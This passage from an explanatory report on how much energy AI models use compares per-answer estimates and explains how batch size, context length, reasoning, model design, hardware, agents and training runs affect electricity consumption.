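| Mistral, July 2025 | None given | Mistral Large 2 | Life-cycle carbon and water | 400 |
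| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, measured | Servers, idle machines and building | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 | Three large open models, estimated | Busy servers and building | 300 (median) |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 0.6 | Free chatbot, estimated | Servers, building and a share of development | Not stated |

Four of the seven figures fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, and Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) notes that several sources converge on a similar figure for simple queries. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch would have estimated about 0.18 Wh if it had assumed 300-token answers, as Oviedo and colleagues did, and OpenAI's figure can't be compared with the others because nobody outside the company knows what it covers. Still, Google's measurement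 and two estimates based on different assumptions were all far below 3 Wh, so 3 Wh was very probably too high for an ordinary chatbot answer in 2025.

All the figures from 2023 to 2025 are now dated. Google's median was 33 times as high in May 2024 as in May 2025, so a one-year gap between two figures can matter more than every other difference between them. Newer disclosures are scarce. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (September 2026) reported that no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use. Two months later, Mukherjee's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (2026) still discussed Google's 2025 study.

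The newest outside estimates come from Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company. Its method, CLEER, measures the energy use of more than 20 open models on known hardware, then matches each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance. Like other attempts to infer energy use from outside, it is limited because a user can't see how many requests share a chip. CLEER also can't be used to check Google's measurement, because its estimates for Gemini start from Google's own disclosure. The *CLEER Dashboard* counts servers, idle capacity and building overhead, as Google does, but its default PUE is 1.45, compared with the 1.09 that Google reports. This difference alone raises a result by a third.

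### Batch size

Energy measurements can differ widely even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues compare two tests of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. It used about 1.72 Wh per prompt in one test and about 0.28 Wh in the other, a sixfold difference.

The higher figure is from AI Energy Score, which processes one request at a time. The lower one appears to come from ML.ENERGY, which keeps a full batch of requests running together. Both focus on GPU energy, so differences in which equipment they count probably explain little of the gap. Batching can explain most of it, because each time the GPU reads the model's parameters (140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers), it uses them for every request in the batch.

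Later measurements have widened the gap. Oviedo and colleagues list two more for the same model with 16-bit numbers: 0.08 Wh, and 0.04 Wh from a newer edition of ML.ENERGY. Both were measured under conditions closer to those of a commercial service. The AI Energy Score result of 1.72 Wh is 43 times the lower figure, partly because it is an average and the lower figure is a median. The answers may also have differed in length.

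Oviedo and colleagues conclude that figures from small or unoptimised tests overstate the energy use of large services by 4 to 20 times. That seems right for a popular chatbot, but the higher figures can apply to services with little traffic. In 2022, researchers measured about 4 Wh per request for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, over 18 days of real use. The service had few users and did not batch their requests. An organisation that runs a large model for a handful of staff could see similar numbers.

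### Answer length, model and hardware

Energy use rises roughly in line with the number of tokens a model writes. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer from 300 tokens to 5,000, a common length for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the median energy rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Quoting the lower figure for a reasoning model's answer could therefore understate its energy use by a factor of ten or more.

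Longer prompts also use more energy. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would use about 2.5 Wh on a query with a 10,000-token document attached, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens. The service would process the document once, so later messages in the conversation would not use that energy again. Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, tend to combine long inputs with long outputs. Our World in Data cites IEA estimates of 1.1 Wh of GPU energy for a standard request to an agent and about 50 Wh for one that involves reasoning.

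The choice of model can make a similar difference. Under the same assumptions about answer length and hardware, Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Energy use for the same task varied more than 30-fold across the models in CLEER. ChatGPT and Gemini may each send a question to any of several models, so "a ChatGPT answer" or "a Gemini answer" does not identify a single model.

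Differences in hardware and number format are easier to correct for, but the corrections add their own errors. To compare figures from different tests, Oviedo and colleagues divide 16-bit results by 1.7 to estimate the energy used with 8-bit numbers, and multiply energy readings from Nvidia's B200 chip by 2.8 to estimate what an H100 would use. The factor of 2.8 is the ratio of the B200's speed to the H100's. Because the B200 also draws more power, the difference in energy use is probably smaller, so the H100 estimates are likely too high.

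### Median and mean

A few very long answers can raise the mean (the total energy divided by the number of answers) well above the median (the middle value). In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the median is 0.31 Wh, but a billion answers use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, a mean of 0.73 Wh. Without the 31% they add for quiet periods, spare machines and networking, the mean is about 0.56 Wh, still nearly twice the median. If one answer in ten is a long one from a reasoning model, the total rises from 0.73 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, or 1.7 Wh per answer, but the median would rise only a little because most answers would still be short.

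Google's median is unusual because it is the average energy per prompt for a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculated that average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts up the ranking until they reached half of the total. The median they report is the average for the model at that point. They couldn't rank individual prompts because Google doesn't measure the energy of each one.

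Suppose an assistant sends 30% of its prompts to a small model that uses 0.1 Wh per prompt on average, 60% to a main model that uses 0.24 Wh, and 10% to a reasoning model that uses 4 Wh. Google's method would give a median of 0.24 Wh, while the mean would be 0.57 Wh. If the reasoning model used 8 Wh instead, the mean would rise to 0.97 Wh and the median would stay the same. An unusually long prompt sent to the main model would raise the median slightly, because the median here is that model's average.

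### Objections to Google's figure

Researchers generally welcomed Google's study. Jae-Won Chung, who helps lead ML.ENERGY, called it the most comprehensive analysis so far (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*). Critics have mostly objected to what Google left out.

Shaolei Ren, who has studied AI's water use, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who published the 2023 estimate as Alex de Vries, objected that Google compared its median with averages from their work. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that they also noted Google did not release the data behind the median. Elsworth and colleagues defend using the median. They say that a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and that these outliers change a lot over time, so a mean would be a poor guide to a typical user's prompt.

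The median for Gemini prompts is useful to someone who wants to know how much energy an ordinary question uses. It can't show how much electricity Gemini uses in total, and it is a poor guide for heavy users. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told Crownhart that asking Gemini for a detailed synopsis of dozens of books would probably take more energy than the median prompt. Publishing the mean as well would address most of these limitations.

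Crownhart notes that Google also withheld the number of prompts Gemini receives, a figure that would allow an estimate of the assistant's total energy demand. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Crownhart that Google's report is no replacement for standardised comparisons. She wants a standard energy score for AI, like the ratings on household appliances.

The figure also leaves out training, images and video. Elsworth and colleagues leave the measurement of training to future work. Savannah Goodman, who leads Google's advanced energy labs, explained in Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) that the company focused on text because people had asked about text prompts most consistently and there was little agreement on how to measure even those. Leaving out training is reasonable in a measurement of inference, as long as readers don't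 take 0.24 Wh to be the full energy behind an answer.

The sharpest dispute is over carbon, and it doesn't affect the electricity figure. Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, using a "market-based" method that credits a company for the clean power it buys, even if the local grid supplies its data centres from other sources. Ren and de Vries-Gao argue that Google should have based its figure on the electricity that actually supplies its sites. With the 2024 grid average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same 0.24 Wh would produce about 0.09 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, including Google's allowance for making the hardware.

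Elsworth and colleagues cite the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, to justify the market-based method. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, considers the method sensible for a figure that covers data centres around the world, but would also like to see the location-based figure because it shows local effects. Google's paper contains the grid averages needed to estimate that figure.

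### Questions to ask about a per-answer figure

- **What equipment does it cover?** A figure for GPUs alone needs scaling up to the whole site. Google's breakdown implies multiplying by 1.7, MIT Technology Review doubled ML.ENERGY's results, and Epoch AI's figures for the H100 (700 watts for the chip, up to about 1,500 with its share of the server and building) imply about 2.1.
- **Does it include development?** If so, the result depends on how much development work the estimate covers and how many answers share it.
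- **Did someone measure it or estimate it?** Only the operator can measure a closed service. An estimate is as good as its assumptions about the model's size, the chips and how busy they are.
- **How many requests shared the chip?** A test of one request at a time suits a private machine, and a test with a full batch suits a busy service. Neither accounts for quiet hours unless the figure includes idle machines.
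- **How long were the prompt and the answer?** The count should include any reasoning the model writes that the user doesn't see.
- **Which model and chip does it describe, and when?** A company's name is not enough, and a figure more than a year old may describe a service that no longer exists.
- **Is it a median or a mean?** A median describes a typical answer. Only a mean can be multiplied by the number of answers to get a total.
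- **Did it start out as watt-hours?** A figure converted from carbon depends on which electricity the accounting assumed.

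## What decides how much energy a response takes?

The energy a text response takes depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes and how much energy each token uses. Energy per token varies with the size of the model, the number of requests that share the chip, and the amount of text that came before. A long answer also raises the energy per token, because it takes up more of the chip's memory and leaves room for fewer requests.

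### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Decoding can't run in parallel in the same way because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) describes prefill as mainly a matter of computation, while decoding puts more demand on memory.

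The 8 billion parameters of a small model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 gigabytes (GB) in 16-bit numbers. An H100 chip can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so fetching the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 16 billion FLOP, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A chip that serves a single request therefore spends about 300 times as long fetching parameters as calculating, and draws a good deal of power throughout.

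In prefill, the chip fetches the model's weights once for all the tokens in the prompt, so a prompt of 300 tokens or more can keep the arithmetic units busy. Real chips don't reach their peak arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, but the difference between the phases is still clear in measurements. On a laptop running a coding agent, *AgentStop* (2026) recorded spikes in GPU power during prefill and a lower, steadier draw during decoding.

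Prefill also uses much less energy per token than generating the answer. The H200 readings by Vellaisamy and colleagues imply about 0.017 joules for each token of a 4,000-token prompt and 0.59 joules for each token of the answer, more than 30 times as much.

### The KV cache

For each new token, the model has to relate that token to all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. To avoid processing the earlier text again every time, the accelerator stores two sets of numbers for each token, called its key and its value, in every layer of the model. This store is the KV cache. Its size is:

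bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 1,024 numbers per key, so each token adds 131,072 bytes (0.13 MB) to the key-value cache. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up 0.13 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens takes up 13 GB, nearly as much as the model itself.

A bigger cache raises energy use in two ways. First, the chip has to read the whole cache for each new token, so tokens take more energy as the text gets longer. Batching does little to reduce this energy, because each request normally has its own cache. Second, a bigger cache limits the batch size, so fewer requests share each fetch of the parameters. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Llama 3.1 8B leaves 64 GB of it free, which is enough for about 490 requests of 1,000 tokens each but only about 60 requests of 8,000.

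Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derive a formula for the GPU energy of a request from these operations:

energy = *a* × prompt tokens + *b* × answer tokens × (prompt tokens + ½ answer tokens) + *c* × answer tokens

The first term is the energy used for prefill, the second is for reading the cache, and the third is for the remaining work on each new token. The half appears because the cache grows steadily as the model generates the answer, so on average it holds the prompt and half of the answer. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the model's design.

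The researchers fitted the formula to measurements of 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s. When they left a model out of the fitting and predicted its energy, the average error was 13%. For Llama 3.1 8B with a 512-token prompt and a 512-token answer, prefill accounts for 26% of the energy and the cache for 38%. The cache's share rises with length because its term contains the product of the prompt and answer lengths.

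### Attention designs

Model designers can shrink the cache by changing the model's attention, which has many parallel parts called heads. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share one set. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share each set, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would be with multi-head attention. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula gives about 150 millijoules per token for a model of this size with multi-head attention, and about 60 if seven heads share each set. A third design, sliding-window attention, relates each new token only to a fixed number of recent ones.

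The four small models that Chkir and colleagues tested cover all three designs. The table shows how much the energy per written token rose when the researchers lengthened the context, meaning the text already in the cache, from 128 to 1,800 tokens:

| Model | Attention | One request | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Multi-head | +19% | +146% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Multi-head | +10% | +145% |
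| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | +3% | +28% |
| Mistral-7B | Grouped-query and sliding-window | +10% | +39% |

The figures for one request are noisy. In a separate test of the same models, Mistral-7B's energy rose by 3% instead of 10%, and Gemma used 2.3 joules per token at 128 tokens of context instead of 3.7. The differences at a batch size of 8 are much too large to be noise of this kind. With eight requests of 1,800 tokens each, OPT-1.3B's caches hold about 2.8 GB, more than its 2.6 GB of parameters, and the chip has to read all of it at every step.

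Chkir and colleagues credit Mistral's flat results partly to its sliding window. That seems unlikely, because the model's published window is 4,096 tokens, longer than any context they tested. The case for grouped-query attention is much stronger, since both the formula and the measurements support it. The number of parameters still matters more at short contexts. At 128 tokens, Mistral-7B used about three times as much energy per token as OPT-1.3B, despite its more efficient attention.

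### Chat and reasoning answers

The broadest set of measurements comes from a January 2026 study in which Chung and colleagues ran 46 models on H100 and B200 chips. The models performed seven tasks: chat, difficult science questions, code completion, questions about images, questions about videos, image generation and video generation. Chung and colleagues varied the batch size and the number of chips, which gave 1,858 configurations. All the results are for GPU energy alone.

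One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, can answer with or without reasoning, so it shows the effect of reasoning without a change of model. On a single B200, the results were:

| | Chat | Science questions with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Joules per token at a batch size of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 | 1.5 |
| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
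| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

The reasoning answer used 0.61 Wh, against 0.026 Wh for the chat answer. Its length accounts for a factor of 11.2. At the same batch size, each token also took 1.49 times as much energy, because the chip had a longer cache to read. Finally, the chip could hold only a quarter as many reasoning requests, which raised the energy per token by another factor of 1.38:

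11.2 × 1.49 × 1.38 = 23

Memory limits the batch size. The model's parameters take up 64 GB of the B200's 180 GB, which leaves at most 116 GB for caches. That is 0.9 GB per request in a batch of 128, but only 0.23 GB in a batch of 512.

Across all the language models, reasoning answers averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules. Chat answers averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules, so reasoning answers used about 25 times as much energy. The two tasks used different questions, so part of the gap comes from harder problems rather than from reasoning itself.

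In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the same mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and off. On problems from AIME, a hard school competition, reasoning raised the average answer length from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and the whole server's energy use from 178 to 313 kilojoules, an increase of about 75% in both. On an easier set, the increase was 21%. The proportional increase from reasoning therefore depends heavily on how long the answer would have been without it.

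In Luo and colleagues' test, the energy per token was the same in both modes to within 1%, whereas in Chung and colleagues' study it doubled. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues ran one request at a time, so a longer answer couldn't displace other requests from the chip.

More reasoning usually improves accuracy, though with diminishing returns. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined their formula with test scores and found that accuracy per joule peaked at a moderate amount of reasoning.

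### Batch size

Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5 in Chung and colleagues' tests, because more requests shared each fetch of the parameters and the chip's fixed power draw. The saving levels off once the arithmetic units are busy, because each further request then adds its full share of work. Qwen 3 Coder 30B A3B reached this point at a batch size of around 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, was still becoming more efficient with larger batches when it ran out of memory on eight B200s.

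Luo and colleagues saw the same effect across a whole server with two smaller Blackwell GPUs. When they raised the rate of chat requests from 1 to 16 a second, the server's power draw rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, but its output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second. Energy per token therefore fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92.

In a larger batch, each user waits longer for each token. An operator that promises fast responses therefore has to run smaller batches, which use more energy per answer.

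Adding chips can also save energy if it makes room for a larger batch. OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS 120B could run batches of only 64 requests on one H100. On two H100s, it could run batches of 2,048, and its lowest energy per token fell by 68%. A single B200 already had enough memory for a large batch, so adding a second only added communication between the chips and raised the energy.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

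Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the model is split into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Chung and colleagues found that it took 3.56 times less energy per token than Qwen 3 32B, which uses all of its parameters for each one.

The saving is large but smaller than the tenfold drop in arithmetic, probably because the tokens in a batch go to different experts, so the chip still has to fetch most of the parameters. All the parameters also have to fit in memory. Qwen 3 235B A22B uses 22 billion parameters per token, yet it took more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model because it had to run on several GPUs. It still used far less than Chung and colleagues would expect from a conventional model with 235 billion parameters.

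### Lower-precision arithmetic

Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need, and recent chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. One might expect this to save energy at any batch size. Chung and colleagues found that it did so reliably only in large batches:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy per token | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
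| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

Using 8-bit numbers adds work, because the chip has to convert and rescale values. In a small batch, this extra work outweighs the benefit of faster arithmetic, since the arithmetic units are mostly idle anyway. In a large batch they are busy, so the faster arithmetic more than makes up for the extra work.

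Lower-precision numbers take up less memory, so a service that is short of memory could run larger batches. The comparisons leave out this advantage because they hold the batch size fixed. Even so, the median saving of 11% is well below what is implied by the factor of 1.7 that Oviedo and colleagues used to convert 16-bit results to 8-bit ones.

### Newer chips

Chung and colleagues also compared the H100 with its successor, the B200, at the same limits on response time. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

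The B200 performs more operations per joule than the older H100. It also has more than twice the memory, so a large model fits on fewer chips and loses less time and energy to communication between them. The cases where H100s used less energy mostly involved tight time limits. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, one B200 could run Qwen 3 30B A3B with a batch of only 64, while two H100s together could run a batch of 128 and used less energy.

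A 35% saving means the H100 typically used about 1.5 times as much energy as the B200. This ratio supports the earlier suspicion that Oviedo and colleagues' conversion factor of 2.8 is too high.

### Images and video

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and refine it into a picture over a fixed number of steps, each of which processes the whole image. The energy therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the size of the model. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 steps, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps. Energy per image varied 20-fold across the models Chung and colleagues tested.

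A video generator refines many frames together, so its energy use also rises with the length of the clip. Generating one video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules of GPU energy (about 7 to 320 Wh), or 10 to more than 100 times as much as an image. The highest figure came from HunyuanVideo, which produced 129 frames at 720p. Resolution can outweigh model size for video too. The 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX 1.5 used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, largely because its frames had 2.6 times as many pixels.

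Users can change many of these settings, so an energy figure "per video" is hard to interpret without the length, resolution and number of steps. Newer chips saved less energy than they did with text. The B200's median saving was 15% for images and 4% for video. Each diffusion step processes the whole image in parallel, much like prefill, so faster memory probably makes less difference.

Including an image or video in the prompt also raises the energy needed for a text answer. Energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times as high with an image and 1.3 to 15 times as high with a video. In the smallest model, much of the increase occurred because the server's CPU had to prepare the pictures first, which left the GPU with too few requests to fill a batch.

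### Why agents use more

Between calls to the model, an agent runs tools, for example to search files or test code, and adds the results to the conversation. Each call then sends the whole conversation to the model again. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, the context after 50 calls is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens in total:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000

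Providers avoid most of the repeated prefill by keeping the KV cache between calls, which is called prompt caching. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) recorded about 480,000 prompt tokens per request in one company's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 99.3% of them came from the cache. The cached text still uses energy, because the chip has to read it for every new token. It also takes up memory while the agent is doing other things. *CacheWise* (2026) found that the Claude Code sessions it analysed had a median length of 36 minutes and that the cache grew throughout.

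Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that an agent's request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times as much with prompt caching. With caching, reading the KV cache accounts for 86% of the energy. These ratios are extrapolations, because the researchers based their energy formula on measurements of prompts up to 4,096 tokens long and put the median agent prompt at 68,000 tokens.

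### Estimates for agent tasks

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives indicative figures for a single request:

| Type of request | GPU energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Text from a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 |
| Text from a large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 |
| Text with reasoning | 7.6 |
| Agent task | 1.14 |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 |

The figures for text come from AI Energy Score, which runs one request at a time. The IEA calculated the agent figures by assuming a moderate task of four to six calls and scaling up the energy use of the 70-billion-parameter model by the number of tokens. It cautions that agents vary widely and that the results indicate only an order of magnitude.

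Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* doubles the last figure to allow for the rest of the data centre. On that basis, someone who gave a reasoning agent four tasks an hour for six hours would use 2.4 kWh, about 7% of the average American's daily electricity use.

### Measurements of coding agents

Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of a coding agent. They gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and recorded the power draw of the whole server. The average task used 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), equivalent to about 35 minutes at the average power draw of 1,406 watts.

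The GPUs used 56% of the energy. Together they drew around 800 watts while the model was running and about 150 watts during tool use, when the CPUs were still busy running commands and tests. Later steps tended to take longer and use more energy than earlier ones. The researchers link this to the growing context.

The agent used 58.4 joules per generated token, 63 times as much as the same server used when it was busy with chat requests. Most of that gap comes from running one request at a time. The mathematics problems, which also ran one at a time, took 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the chat figure. Long contexts and pauses for tools can account for the remaining factor of two.

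A commercial service would share its chips among many agents, so the same task would probably take far less than 830 Wh there. At the busy server's 0.92 joules per token, the roughly 51,000 tokens the agent wrote would take only 13 Wh, but that estimate is too low because the server's chat requests had much shorter contexts and used no tools. The true figure for a model of this size on similar hardware should be between the two. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* found that measured energy generally rose with the complexity of the agent set-up.

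Only estimates exist for the energy consumed by the commercial agents that many programmers use. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 752 tasks and 0.99 billion tokens. Tokens read from the cache made up 94.8% of the total, and the model wrote one token for every 260 it read this way. A typical call had about 153,000 cached tokens, 800 new ones and a 389-token answer.

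The researchers estimated the energy in two ways. EcoLogits, an open-source tool that counts only the tokens written, gave about 10 kWh for the whole period. Their own method, which extends the H100 estimates described earlier to include cached text, gave 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh depending on the assumed size of the models. The two results work out to about 13 and 330 Wh per task. The tasks averaged about five calls each, in line with the IEA's assumption, and the IEA's figure of 50 Wh falls between the two results.

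EcoLogits's estimate is almost certainly too low for this kind of work, because it doesn't account for the context. Even Llama 3.1 8B would read 20 GB of cache for each new token in the typical call. At 26 picojoules per bit, the H100's rate when it reads memory at full power, these reads would take 0.45 Wh over the whole answer, more than Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt.

About 90% of the higher estimate comes from reading the cache, but Vartziotis and colleagues had checked their method only on requests with 500-token prompts and no cached text. When they calculated the energy for cache reads at the H100's rate, their lower estimate fell from 105 to 33 kWh, still 4.6 times the corresponding EcoLogits figure. They place their results towards the high end of the plausible range, which seems right.

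How people use an agent also affects its energy use. The average context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of what the model processed was left over from earlier tasks. Starting a new session for each task would have cut the higher estimate by 61%, though the real saving would be smaller because the agent would sometimes have to find the same information again.

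## How much energy does a training run take?

The final training run of one of the largest recent models probably takes about 100 gigawatt-hours (1 GWh is a million kWh) or more, though nobody outside the companies that train these models has meter readings to confirm it. Runs for smaller models take from a few hundred megawatt-hours (1 MWh is 1,000 kWh) to several gigawatt-hours.

### Metering and calculating

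The most direct method is to record the whole cluster's power throughout the run and add it up. *OLMo* (2024), a paper on a set of open language models with 7 billion parameters, describes an approximation of this. The developers measured the power of one server every 25 milliseconds, averaged the readings over the whole run, and multiplied by the number of servers. They then added 10% for the building's overhead and got 239 MWh. This method assumes that the other servers drew as much power as the one they measured.

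Someone has to set up the metering before the run starts. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, point out that it is usually impossible to retrieve power readings months or years later. The alternative is to apply the identity that links operations to watt-hours, here in two steps:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

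energy = chip-hours × average power per chip, with its share of the server and cooling

Suppose a run takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is a realistic size, since Ostrovsky gives about the same figure for recent leading models. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed it was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the calculation is:

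10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35 × 3,600) = 80 million chip-hours

80 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW = 112 GWh

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish this run in about 33 days. The electricity would supply nearly 11,000 American households for a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and power. Epoch AI generally puts training utilisation at 30 to 50%, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for the main part of training on the H800. The H800 is a variant of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips.

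The best evidence on power comes from Newkirk and colleagues, who combined readings from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published readings from larger clusters. Even in demanding training jobs, the servers drew on average no more than 76% of their 10.2-kilowatt rating. That is 0.97 kilowatts per chip, or about 1.1 with 10% added for the building. At the high end, Epoch AI's assumptions for an H100 cluster imply a peak of 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including everything else on the site.

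| Utilisation | Chip-hours (millions) | GWh at 1.1 kW | GWh at 1.4 kW | GWh at 1.7 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 | 206 | 262 | 318 |
| 35% | 80 | 88 | 112 | 136 |
| 50% | 56 | 62 | 79 | 95 |

The highest result is about five times the lowest, mostly because of differences in utilisation. The true range is probably narrower. Chips that do less arithmetic also tend to draw less power, so 15% utilisation is unlikely to occur with a draw of 1.7 kilowatts. Newkirk and colleagues used this relationship to predict a server's power from the number of operations it performed, with an average error of 11.4%. Estimates from rated power were off by 27 to 37%.

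If a developer publishes its chip-hours, the first step and its guess about utilisation are unnecessary, but few developers publish enough information. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) could work out chip-hours from the length of the run and the number of chips for only 15% of the models in Epoch AI's database, and had to estimate them from the number of operations and the type of chip for another 11%.

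### The architecture-search figure and its correction

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, made some of the first estimates of the energy used to train language models. They trained several models for up to a day each on their own GPUs and sampled the power drawn by the GPUs and CPUs. They then multiplied the average power by the training times and numbers of chips reported in the original papers, and by a PUE of 1.58, the global average at the time. They estimated 201 kWh for Transformer (big), a translation model with 213 million parameters, and 1,507 kWh for BERT, a language model from Google.

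The most quoted figure was far larger, at 656,347 kWh. It was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, and reported that it took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy by assuming that each step took as long as a step of Transformer (big) on eight GPUs. They converted the result to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times their figure for a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel.

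Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the estimate was 88 times too high. They knew the details because their team included the people who ran the search. To save time and money, the search had tested designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. It used a smaller model, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and batches an eighth of the size. These two differences made the estimate about 18.7 times too high. Google's own chips also needed 3.3 times less energy than the GPUs in the estimate, and its data centre had a PUE of 1.10. The search actually used about 7.5 MWh.

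Patterson and colleagues accept that the necessary details were scattered through the original paper, so the mistake was easy to make. The popular press made a second mistake by presenting the search as the training of a single model. Developers don't normally repeat a search for each model, and the Evolved Transformer design was later used for other tasks without a new search.

Strubell and colleagues' figures were probably too low for ordinary training runs. They measured only the power used by the GPUs, processors and memory, which came to 189 watts per GPU for Transformer (big). Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts on the same type of GPU because they included fans, power supplies and network switches. Their figure for training the model on the same number of GPUs for the same time was 316 kWh, more than 50% higher than Strubell and colleagues' figure.

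### GPT-3, LaMDA and BLOOM

Patterson and colleagues also produced the standard figure for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had published the number of operations used in training, 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup>. It told the researchers that each V100, an older Nvidia GPU, performed 24.6 trillion operations per second and drew 330 watts, including its share of the server's power. The data centre's PUE was 1.10.

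3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (24.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3,600) = 3.55 million chip-hours

3.55 million chip-hours × 0.33 kW × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

The result is therefore calculated from good measurements rather than metered over the whole run. The researchers didn't know how many chips OpenAI had used, so they assumed 10,000, a figure from an Nvidia press release, which implies a run of 14.8 days. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) gives the same energy but a run of 34 days. The difference in duration doesn't affect the energy, because fewer chips would have taken longer to do the same work.

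The number of operations alone is a poor guide to how much energy a training run takes. According to *LaMDA* (2022), training the largest version of LaMDA, Google's model for conversation, took 13% more operations than training GPT-3 but used only 451 MWh, about a third of the energy. The two types of chip had almost the same peak speed, but Google's ran at 56.5% utilisation, compared with about 20% for GPT-3, which explains nearly all of the difference.

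The power figure in the LaMDA calculation, 289 watts per chip, came from an earlier model. This is a reasonable shortcut because Patterson and colleagues found that average power on a given type of chip varied by only 2 to 11% between models.

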